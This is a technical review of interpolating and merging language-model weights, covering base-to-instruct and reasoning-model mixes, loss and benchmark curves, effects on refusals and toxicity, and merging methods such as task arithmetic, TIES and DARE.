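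The remaining barriers are also larger than they look. Li and Shen learned the transformations on WikiText's training articles and measured the barriers on its test articles, which gave the mixed models an advantage over the endpoints. For Pythia-1B, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 17.7 at each endpoint, but it drops to 13.0 a tenth of the way between them before rising to 22.3 in the middle. The rise from that low point is 0.54 nats, more than twice the reported barrier, which is measured from the endpoints.

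Matching preserved the ability to answer questions less well. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9 percent, the unmatched mix 35.5 and the matched mix 64.4. On the easier ARC science questions, the scores were 56.7, 29.1 and 37.2. Matching therefore repairs much of the damage on one kind of text, but it does not come close to replacing a shared pretrained starting point.

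### Base and instruct versions of released models

Ordinary alignment training begins from a pretrained model, so the aligned model's neurons should stay matched to the base model's. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, checked this in eight pairs of released base and instruct models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Wang compared the stack of similar blocks between the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which produces the logits.

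Post-training changed almost every weight matrix, but only slightly. The cosine similarity between base and instruct weights (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was at least 0.99 in every pair. The average size of the change, relative to the base weights, ranged from 0.6 percent for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Models that changed more tended to gain more on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but the reason is unclear because there were only eight pairs and their training recipes differed.

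Wang shuffled the 8,960 neurons in one block of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base to confirm that the high cosine similarities reflect matched neurons. The block still computed the same function, but its cosine similarity to the instruct version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Shuffling attention heads in three models lowered the cosine similarity of the attention weights to between 0.07 and 0.15.

Wang then moved the blocks from the variant's weights to the base's in steps of a tenth, either one block at a time or all together, and measured the loss at each step on a small sample of WikiText (24 passages of 512 tokens). The table shows the largest rise above the variant's own loss, in nats.

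| Base model and variant | One block moved | All blocks moved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.0000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.0004 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.0016 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.0062 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Coder | 9.09 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Math | 6.52 | 7.75 |

In each of the first four pairs, the loss fell steadily from the instruct model to the base, by a total of 0.04 to 0.09 nats. Because the loss stayed between its two endpoint values, the barrier (its largest rise above a straight line between them) must be below 0.09 nats. This is good evidence that, after ordinary post-training, the interpolated models still predict everyday text well, but it doesn't show what happens to instruction-following or other skills.

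In Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, moving the interior blocks had little effect on the loss, but moving only the last block raised it by 2.76 nats, and moving only the first raised it by 0.15.

The Coder and Math models come from continued pretraining, in which developers train a base model further on a large body of code or mathematics. Wang compared four of them with their Qwen2.5 bases and found average cosines between 0.53 and 0.75. These are far below the instruct models' cosines but far above the 0.002 for shuffled neurons, which suggests that most neurons changed a lot but kept their positions.

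Wang's figures for the size of these changes are less reliable. Two equally large sets of weights with a cosine of 0.70 differ by about 77 percent of the size of either set, but Wang reports 36 percent for Coder-1.5B. The 83 percent reported for Coder-7B, which has a cosine of 0.64, is about right. Wang probably calculated the smaller models' figures by dividing by the combined size of both sets of weights instead of the size of one, which halves the result.

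### Is the seven-nat rise real?

Taken at face value, the Coder result is strange. The 6.73-nat rise comes at the base end of the line, so it would mean that, in a Wikipedia article, the Qwen2.5-1.5B base typically gives the correct next token about 840 times less probability than its code-trained descendant does. Continued pretraining on code has no obvious way to improve prediction of ordinary prose that much.

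Wang's other results rule this reading out. The instruct test used the same Qwen2.5-1.5B base and the same text, and the loss at the base end was slightly lower than the instruct model's. If the base ends of the Coder and Math lines were also the intact base, with loss L, the Coder model's loss would be L − 6.73 and the Math model's L − 7.75. A loss can't be negative, so L would have to be at least 7.75 nats, a perplexity above 2,300. The intact base models with 1 to 1.8 billion weights that Li and Shen tested scored between 2.7 and 2.9 nats on WikiText. The comparison is rough because models split text into tokens differently, but that can't account for a gap of five nats.

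The most likely explanation is that the endpoint is a hybrid of the two models. Wang's formula interpolates only the blocks. The embedding table, final normalization and output layer appear to keep the variant's values, as they do in Wang's memory-saving software based on the same idea. At the "base" end of the Coder line, the base's 28 blocks would then receive vectors from the Coder's embedding table and pass their results to the Coder's output layer. This hardly matters for an instruct model, because those parts have barely changed, but after heavy continued pretraining they may no longer work with the base's blocks.

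The single-block results suggest the same thing. Moving only the first block of the Coder model to its base values raised the loss by 9.09 nats, more than moving all 28 blocks did. This would make sense if the main problem were a mismatch between neighbouring parts, since a full set of base blocks at least fits together. If the base's blocks were simply bad at ordinary text, adding more of them shouldn't lower the loss.

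Position settings, which affect how attention heads represent the distance between two tokens, could add to the mismatch. Many models store these settings in a configuration file outside the trained weights, so someone who loads the base's blocks into the variant's network would keep the variant's settings without noticing. Wang does not report which settings the runs used.

The Llama-3.2-1B result may have the same flaw. Its base endpoint scored 5.91 nats, about twice the expected value for an intact model of that size, and nearly all the damage came from the block next to the output layer. Unlike for Qwen, no second measurement of the base model is available to settle the matter. But the 2.7-nat rise is weak evidence that the real Llama base and instruct models are disconnected.

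These experiments don't show whether a barrier separates the Qwen2.5 base from its Coder and Math descendants. Even a real rise in loss at the base end wouldn't by itself be a barrier. A proper test would first check that the intact base reproduces its normal loss, then interpolate every weight, including the embeddings and output layer. If the two models use different position settings, the test would also need to report the loss curve under each.

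### Which base should a user interpolate towards?

Suppose a developer takes a general base model, trains it further on a large body of code, and then aligns the result. The aligned model is the sum of three parts:

θ_aligned = θ_original + τ_code + τ_alignment

Interpolating towards the original base gives θ_original + α(τ_code + τ_alignment). Interpolating towards the checkpoint where alignment started gives θ_original + τ_code + α·τ_alignment. At α = 0.8, the first removes a fifth of both the code training and the alignment, while the second removes a fifth of the alignment and keeps all the code training. The right base for an instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder is therefore the Coder base model, not the general Qwen2.5 base.

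Interpolating from the checkpoint the aligned model came from would be the better choice even if the line from another checkpoint were just as smooth, because the purpose is usually to recover what the model lost in alignment. It is probably also safer, because instruct models tend to stay close to that checkpoint, though this isn't guaranteed. Wang found that post-training changed the first Gemma-2B model's weights by 61 percent of their size, compared with 5 percent for its successor, but didn't measure the loss along the line between the older model's base and post-trained weights. None of these studies compares the two options directly.

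If the missing skill disappeared during code training, the later checkpoint won't have it either, so the original base is still useful. It then makes sense to give each part its own coefficient, θ_original + β·τ_code + α·τ_alignment, and lower β from 1 in small steps while testing both code and general skills. If the developer released only the original base, the user can't separate τ_code from τ_alignment and can only shrink both together, starting close to the aligned model and stopping when either code or general performance drops unexpectedly.

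## What do the curves of real language models look like?

The most detailed published curve runs between two post-trained models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, interpolated between two released versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version, at α = 0, gives short, direct answers. The Thinking version, at α = 1, reasons at length, writes a marker that closes the reasoning, and then answers. On the study's measure of weight difference, the two are 0.027 apart, while the pretrained base is 0.056 from one and 0.064 from the other. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the longer line from a base model to an aligned one.

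### Two answering styles on one line

Wu and colleagues used three tests. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. AIME 2025 is a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. They sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and eight to each item in the other two tests, then averaged the scores.

| α | IFEval score | Tokens per IFEval answer | AIME score | AIME answers with explicit reasoning | Tokens per AIME answer | GPQA score |
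|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 46.6 | 0% | 15,097 | 41.3 |
| 0.2 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 52.2 | 0% | 16,794 | 48.9 |
| 0.4 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 55.8 | 1.4% | 12,448 | 61.3 |
| 0.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 62.5 | 59.6% | 11,189 | 64.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 71.0 | 100% | 12,681 | 66.2 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 80.5 | 99.9% | 17,574 | 66.2 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 80.4 | 99.9% | 22,813 | 65.8 |

The AIME score rises until α = 0.8 and then levels off. The IFEval score dips to 14.7 points below the worse endpoint's score at α = 0.5, but is above that endpoint's score again at α = 0.6.

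Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Below α = 0.4, the closing marker almost never appears, but IFEval answers grow more than fivefold in length. Between 0.4 and 0.6, explicit reasoning goes from almost absent to universal and the AIME score rises by 15 points. The share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stays at 90 percent there, so the mixed models could already solve those problems and became more reliable. Above 0.6, AIME answers nearly double in length, and from 0.8 onwards the extra length brings no gain.

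The same stages appeared in a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, but the switch came later. The share of AIME answers with explicit reasoning was 1.5 percent at α = 0.55, 48.1 percent at 0.6 and 100 percent at 0.8. The IFEval dip was also much shallower, from 83.4 at the Instruct end to 78.8 at α = 0.6. In a third pair, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Llama-3.1-8B, the switch fell between α = 0.4 and 0.8.

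Wu and colleagues also tested one point on a true base-to-aligned line, apparently at α = 0.8, by mixing the Thinking model with the pretrained Qwen3-4B base. Every AIME answer still contained explicit reasoning, but the score was 67.7, compared with 80.5 for the corresponding mix with the Instruct model. The IFEval score fell only from 87 to 85. The mix with the base still solved 93.3 percent of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, so the loss was again mainly in reliability.

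*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes the line between the first pair of models (both Qwen3-4B) as smooth and monotonic. Average accuracy along it on five mathematics benchmarks was 78.4, 81.0, 85.3, 89.9 and 88.2 at α = 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which fits that description apart from a small drop at the end. But the share of answers with explicit reasoning changed abruptly, from 0 percent at α = 0 and 0.3 to 64 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7 and 1.

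### How a smooth change in weights flips a behaviour

Suppose a model can begin its answer in one of two ways, and p is the probability that it starts reasoning. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the choice is between two tokens, the log-odds equal the difference between their logits, and for small updates the logits change almost linearly with α. For example, the log-odds might be 40(α − 0.5).

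| α | Log-odds | Probability of reasoning | Loss on the reasoning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | about 0% | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | −4 | 2% | 4.02 |
| 0.45 | −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 20 | about 100% | 0.00 |

The weights and the log-odds change at a constant rate, but almost all of the change in behaviour happens within a fifth of the line. There is also no loss barrier. At the midpoint, the loss on this token is 0.69, far below 10, the average of the losses at the two ends.

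The measurements on Qwen3-4B fit this picture well. On AIME, shares of 1.4 and 59.6 percent correspond to log-odds of −4.3 and 0.4, which gives a slope of about 46 per unit of α. Extending that slope to α = 0.6 predicts 99 percent, and Wu and colleagues measured 100 percent.

The slope can be this steep because an answering style usually involves more than one token. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If two openings differ in ten tokens, and the difference in log-probability at each one shifts by 4 between the endpoints, the total shift is about 40.

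Contributions from different parts of the network can add up in the same way. Wu and colleagues set only some of the 36 layers to the α = 0.8 mix and left the rest as in the Instruct model. Mixing only the middle third produced explicit reasoning in 10.6 percent of AIME answers, mixing only the last third produced it in 31.2 percent, and mixing both produced it in 100 percent. Adding log-odds can account for this. If the Instruct model's log-odds of explicit reasoning were −8, the middle third would add 5.9 and the last third 7.2, which would bring the log-odds to about 5, a probability of 99 percent.

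Averaging the loss over many tokens can hide such a switch. If the probability of one marker falls from 98 to 2 percent, the loss on that token rises by about 4 nats. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this raises the average loss by only about 0.004 nats. Ordinary web text doesn't contain the marker, so its loss may not change.

Averaging over questions can also make an abrupt change look gradual, because the switch comes at different values of α for different questions. At α = 0.5, Yang and colleagues found explicit reasoning in 83 percent of answers to easy school problems but only 50 percent of answers to AIME 2024 problems. They used this variation to choose a separate α for each question. Their best method averaged 91.6 percent accuracy, compared with 89.9 percent for a fixed α of 0.7, at about the same output length.

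### Where the instruction-following dip comes from

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall in IFEval scores to prompts that limit the length of the answer. The token counts are consistent with this up to α = 0.4, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the score is lowest at α = 0.5, where the answers are less than half as long as at 0.4.

Mixed formats probably account for much of the rest. One prompt asked the model to choose one of three phrases and write nothing else. The mix at α = 0.4 wrote a paragraph of reasoning, then the wrong marker (one meant for calling a tool), then a correct phrase. The Thinking model wrote a similar paragraph but ended it with the correct closing marker. Since the Thinking model scores 86.6 on IFEval despite its long reasoning, the scoring program presumably ignores everything before that marker. Without the marker, the reasoning would count as part of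 the answer and break the instruction.

A dip can arise even if both behaviors become steadily more common as α increases. Suppose the log-odds of reasoning are 40(α − 0.4), the log-odds of writing the closing marker are 40(α − 0.5), and the marker appears only after reasoning. At α = 0.45, 88 percent of answers contain reasoning and 12 percent of answers close it, so 76 percent contain unclosed reasoning. Unclosed reasoning is practically absent at α = 0 and α = 1.

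At the real midpoint, the average IFEval score was 68.8 percent, and 69.9 percent of answers had the marker. If those answers did as well as the answers at α = 0.6, the rest scored only about 29 percent. For 93.0 percent of prompts, at least one of the eight answers was correct, nearly matching the Thinking model's 94.5 percent, so the mixed model could follow most of the instructions but didn't do so consistently.

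In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in a different kind of hybrid, which combined layers from a large reasoning model and a smaller one. Some of these hybrids wrote malformed closing markers and lost points on IFEval because its scorer read only the text after the marker. They did well on a knowledge test that didn't depend on the marker.

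A dip like this is still a breakdown for anyone using the model, because their software may rely on the same marker to find the answer. Changing how the software extracts answers may fix the problem, but it would not help if the mixed model could no longer do the task.

### A steep loss curve towards a good model

Loss can also mislead in the other direction, by rising steeply towards a model that works well. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a fixed collection of mathematics solutions written by a stronger model. Each copy used a different training loss:

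- SFT imitates every solution.
- RIFT weights each solution by its reward.
- Offline GRPO compares a solution's reward with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of solutions and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

The researchers then interpolated between pairs of these copies, which all started from the same already aligned model. Along each line, they measured the loss on the correct final answer to school mathematics problems, placed straight after the question with no working. The loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93 between SFT and offline GRPO, then fell steadily from 4.93 to 2.25 between offline GRPO and RIFT. From RIFT to DPO, they report losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, which they call a sharp, non-monotonic barrier.

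These three losses only rise, so no reported mix has a higher loss than the DPO model. The size of the barrier depends on its definition and on where the three points lie. If they are the start, middle and end of the line, a straight line between the endpoint losses gives 6.23 at the midpoint, and the measured loss is 0.83 higher. But the study reports that the rise occurs above α = 0.5 and gives RIFT's loss as 2.25 on the other line. This suggests that 3.82 is the loss at the midpoint and 7.06 the loss at α = 0.75, where the straight line between the endpoint losses gives 7.04, only 0.02 lower.

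| Position of the 3.82 loss | Barrier against the straight line | Against the plain average | Against the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT end | 0.83 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

On the second reading, which fits the study's other numbers better, the reported points show practically no barrier by the straight-line definition.

The metric also penalises the DPO model for writing out its reasoning before the answer. Nikolich and colleagues warn that DPO solutions are much longer (a median of 5,100 characters on correctly solved competition problems, compared with 1,100 for SFT), so the model is unlikely to give a bare answer immediately. The DPO model has the highest loss on this measure but solves 93.5 percent of the school problems, while the other fine-tuned models solve 87 to 88 percent. The original Instruct model solves 94.0 percent, and DPO moved its weights far less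 than the other methods did. The line from RIFT to DPO is therefore close to a line from RIFT back to the starting model.

Nikolich and colleagues conclude that interpolation "destroys the solution" even after accounting for length. They report no accuracy for the mixed models, so the conclusion doesn't follow from their results. Sampling full solutions at the same values of α would test it directly.

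### From a base model to its instruct version

Loss on ordinary text changes smoothly along true base-to-instruct lines. Zhou and colleagues interpolated between the Qwen3-4B base and several post-trained versions of it and found no sharp barriers on the Pile, a broad collection of text. The loss rose towards the post-trained end, as expected on text resembling pretraining data. On instruction-following data the curves were also smooth but had different slopes. The curves stayed smooth after the researchers removed about half the layers from each model and trained the smaller models to imitate the originals.

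Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, give the fullest record of how interpolated models behave. They tested seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with α going from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. For example, a model that is 90 percent confident but right 40 percent of the time has a calibration error of 0.5.

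The curves for Gemma-3-12B are mostly gradual. These are its results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge and reasoning test, and on IFEval.

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 44.0 | 0.126 | 26.4 |
| 0.4 | 44.2 | 0.221 | 41.4 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.312 | 49.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.2 | 0.395 | 67.7 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.431 | 75.1 |
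| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 |

Accuracy peaks between the base and instruct models, while calibration error and instruction-following rise towards the instruct model. Hu and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than four points over the instruct model for the 12B and 27B Gemmas. The base model is the more accurate endpoint in both cases, and the gains over it are about 2 and 2.5 points. At α = 0.4, the 12B model is close to its highest accuracy but has only 38 percent of the improvement in instruction-following from base to instruct.

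The curves of other model families are less even. The next table shows IFEval scores for mixes made with SLERP, a variant of averaging that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

| Model | α = 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | Share of total gain in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9 | 35.5 | 60.8 | 70.4 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 2% |
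| Gemma-3-27B | 20.3 | 51.9 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 41.2 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.9 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 58.0 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 51.4 | 56.8 | 71.4 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 73.0 | 52% |

None of these curves dips below both endpoints at the points shown, but for Llama, moving one tenth of the way from the aligned model to the base loses half of the improvement. Llama's calibration error on MMLU-Pro stays near 0.06 up to α = 0.9 and then jumps to 0.191.

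The jumps may come partly from how the models were tested. Hu and colleagues also extended the Gemma-3-12B line past the instruct model. Calibration error on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.036 from α = 0.8 to 0.9, by 0.102 from 0.9 to 1, and by only 0.015 from 1 to 1.1. The two other benchmarks with calibration measurements show the same bend at α = 1, the released model. The weights change smoothly through that point, so there is no particular reason to expect them to cause a bend there, but testing the released instruct models with a different prompt format from the mixes could cause one. The 12B model's IFEval score has no matching jump, though a format difference needn't affect every test. Runs at α = 0.95 and 0.99 with identical prompts would settle whether the testing contributed to the jumps.

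Further extrapolation did collapse performance. At α = 2, IFEval fell to 10.4 and accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 55.8 to 0.6 percent.

The curve for Qwen2.5-7B is even stranger. With linear interpolation, the IFEval score goes 31.1, 23.1, 43.3, 27.0, 50.1, 32.7, 34.0, 36.4, 56.9 as α goes from 0.1 to 0.9. With SLERP, it rises almost steadily from 31.6 to 56.8. Yet the two methods give nearly identical weights when the endpoints are this similar. For two equally long sets of weights with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the straight-line midpoint is only 0.25 percent shorter than the midpoint of the arc. The two methods also have similar accuracy on the other benchmarks.

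The zigzagging linear scores seem to fall on two smooth curves. At α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, they are within three points of the SLERP scores. The other five form a lower curve, rising from 23.1 to 36.4. Testing some of the models with one setting and the rest with another, such as a different prompt template or rule for ending an answer, would produce this pattern. The zigzag is therefore poor evidence that performance changes erratically along the path through weight space.

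Training a base model to reason produces a different kind of trade-off. Yang and colleagues' second pair is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, although their results table labels it "Instruct".

| α | School problems solved | AIME 2024 score | Tokens per AIME answer | AIME answers with explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.3% | 20.0 | 1,470 | 0% |
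| 0.3 | 85.5% | 23.3 | 3,459 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 20.0 | 15,330 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 91.2% | 36.7 | 18,693 | 50% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 43.3 | 17,887 | 100% |

The midpoint model beats both original models on easy problems, but on AIME it scores no better than the base model while generating ten times as much text. A sweep that recorded only accuracy would not show the extra length.

### Refusals, toxicity and diversity

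In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how safety changes between the LLaMA2-7B base model and its chat version. They gave each mix of the two models' weights 80 harmful requests and used a keyword detector to count how many it failed to refuse. With the chat model's prompt format, mixes near the chat model were as safe as the chat model itself. Results at the base end were harder to interpret because the base model, in this format, often repeated the safety instructions it had been given, and the detector counted this as a refusal.

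They also moved the weights of aligned models in random directions. The models kept refusing up to a certain distance and then stopped almost in a single step, while their general ability declined gradually. This is what we would expect if refusal depends on a threshold and ability is spread over many separate decisions, although random directions differ from the line back to the base model.

Hu and colleagues' more recent safety sweep is less reassuring about models close to the instruct model. They used ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

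| Test and model | α = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, Gemma-3-12B | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| ToxiGen, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| WMDP, Gemma-3-12B | 56.2 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| WMDP, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

At α = 0.9, Gemma has lost about two thirds of the ToxiGen improvement and Qwen has lost all of it. The jump at the instruct end may again reflect different prompt formats, but a developer who relies on the ToxiGen gain can't assume that a 90 percent instruct mix keeps it.

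Gemma's flat stretch may be another threshold effect. The evaluation software that Hu and colleagues used normally runs ToxiGen as a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hateful. A model that gives the same answer to almost every item would keep the same score until its answers began to change, here at about α = 0.6. If Hu and colleagues used this format, the test measures how well the model recognizes hateful text, rather than whether it refuses requests or produces toxic text itself.

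The scores don't quite support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no mix is less safe than the base model. All nine Qwen mixes score 1 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma mixes score higher than both endpoints on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, and the Gemma result fits the peak in general knowledge between the endpoints. Still, a mix can recover hazardous knowledge along with useful knowledge.

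Researchers have measured answer diversity less finely. For Gemma-3-12B, Hu and colleagues plotted the number of distinct ideas in a set of answers against the quality of those answers. The instruct model repeated itself, the base model gave varied but less useful answers, and some mixes had a better balance of diversity and quality than points on a straight line between the two models. On a test of predicting how groups of people answer survey questions, the best mix scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruct model.

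### What a sweep has to measure

A sweep should measure the skill that alignment damaged, the behaviour that alignment added, and safety. Loss on ordinary text is a quick first check for severe damage, but it can't replace sampled answers. The sweep should also measure calibration separately, since confidence can change a great deal while accuracy barely moves.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) measures diversity in three ways, using 100 sampled solutions per problem: the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, and how similar the texts are in meaning. The share of distinct answers can be low simply because the model is usually right, so the other two measures are useful.

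On Qwen3-4B, testing only at α = 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would have given IFEval scores of 83.5, 79.7, 86.9 and 86.6 and missed most of the dip. If a behaviour's log-odds change by 40 between α = 0 and α = 1, its probability goes from 5 to 95 percent within an α interval of 0.15. Steps of 0.1 place only one or two points in that interval, so a sensible plan is to start with steps of 0.1 and add steps of 0.02 to 0.05 wherever a score, the answer length or the format changes quickly. Extra points between 0.9 and 1 are also useful because many users will want a mix close to the aligned model. On a test with 500 prompts and one answer to each, a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about two points, so repeated samples are needed to confirm small bumps.

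At every α, the researcher should record the answer length, how many answers reached the length limit, and how many had a valid format. Scoring the answers twice, once strictly and once with a more tolerant method of finding the final answer, helps separate lost skills from broken formatting. The endpoints and the mixes should share the same software, prompt template, sampling settings and stopping rules. If the two models normally use different templates, the researcher should test every α, including the endpoints, with both.

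## Do conflicting weight changes explain failed merges?

Merging several specialist models usually loses some of their skill, and sometimes produces a model worse than the base they all came from. The size of the specialists' weight changes predicts which merges fail better than conflicts between those changes do. Conflicts are the usual explanation, because when two specialists change the same weight in opposite directions, merging them cancels part of both changes. However, such conflicts are very common and predict failure poorly.

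### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, popularised the idea of editing a model by adding and subtracting task vectors:

θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K)

Researchers usually choose the coefficient λ by testing several values on held-out data. With one task vector, λ equals α, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model.

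"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. Each task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Adding two task vectors to the original model kept 98.9 percent of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2 percent. To reduce toxic output, the paper fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

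Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity was close to zero), and suggest that this is why adding them does little damage. But orthogonal vectors can still have many sign conflicts. The vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are orthogonal, yet they move the first weight in opposite directions. Across millions of weights, two unrelated task vectors will have opposite signs about half the time, so we should expect frequent sign conflicts even when merging works well.

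### How TIES handles a conflict

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method to reduce this cancellation. It has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20 percent by absolute size) and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes across specialists. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that weight.
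3. **Average the agreeing values.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and changes in the other direction.

The method then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base weights.

Suppose one specialist changes a weight by +0.03 and another changes it by −0.01, and both changes survive trimming. The plain average is +0.01. In TIES, the changes sum to +0.02, so the elected sign is positive and the average includes only the +0.03 change. With λ = 1, the merged weight changes by the full +0.03.

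TIES favors the first specialist instead of compromising between the two. It sets the merged weight to the first specialist's exact value, which is 0.04 away from the second's, while the plain average is 0.02 away from each. TIES works best if the larger change matters more, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which sets a random share p of the changes in each task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. This keeps the expected change to each weight the same. With 90 percent of the changes removed, the fine-tuned models' internal representations still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to those before removal.

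### How much does resolving conflicts help?

TIES improved on task arithmetic in most of the original tests. It raised average accuracy from 73.3 to 76.9 percent when merging seven tasks into T5-large, but the separate specialist models averaged 88.8 percent, so most of the loss remained. Yadav and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. The second column below is for a version of the text model T0-3B in which they trained only small vectors that rescale the network's internal signals.

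| Part removed | T5-base | T0-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Averaging only the agreeing values | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Tuning λ (fixed at 1 instead) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Sign election is worth 1.1 to 1.4 points. The last two parts, which mainly control the size of the merged change, are worth more.

A second test makes signs look more important. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all 11 tasks together, TIES's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0 percent on the T0-3B tasks, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. Correct signs clearly help, but getting them this way required the jointly trained model, which already does what the merge is meant to do. The test also doesn't show that a merge with more sign conflict is more likely to fail.

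On public models, TIES loses its advantage over task arithmetic. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested six merging methods on 16 general benchmarks. It used 12 published fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models, merged in groups of two to 12. With all 12 fine-tunes merged, task arithmetic beat the starting model in all four cases, by about 1 percent on average. TIES beat the starting model in three of the four, by about 0.1 percent on average.

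The settings partly explain these results. For TIES, Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10 percent of weight changes and scaled them by λ = 0.1, compared with λ = 1 for task arithmetic. An update that small can do little harm or good. Two methods that rebuild the merged update from its main directions (Iso-C and TSV-Merge) moved the weights much further from the starting model, and their accuracy fell as more fine-tuned models were merged.

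### Do some tasks refuse to merge?

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested whether failure depends more on the method or on the tasks. They fine-tuned each of eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families separately on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each model using five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP.

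They also used 64 specialists from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection based on Mistral-7B. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small, low-rank addition to each weight matrix. They merged these specialists in 25 random groups of eight, using the first three methods. In about two thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30 percent below the specialist on at least one task.

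The GLUE results for Qwen2.5-7B show how uneven the damage was.

| Task | Specialist | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
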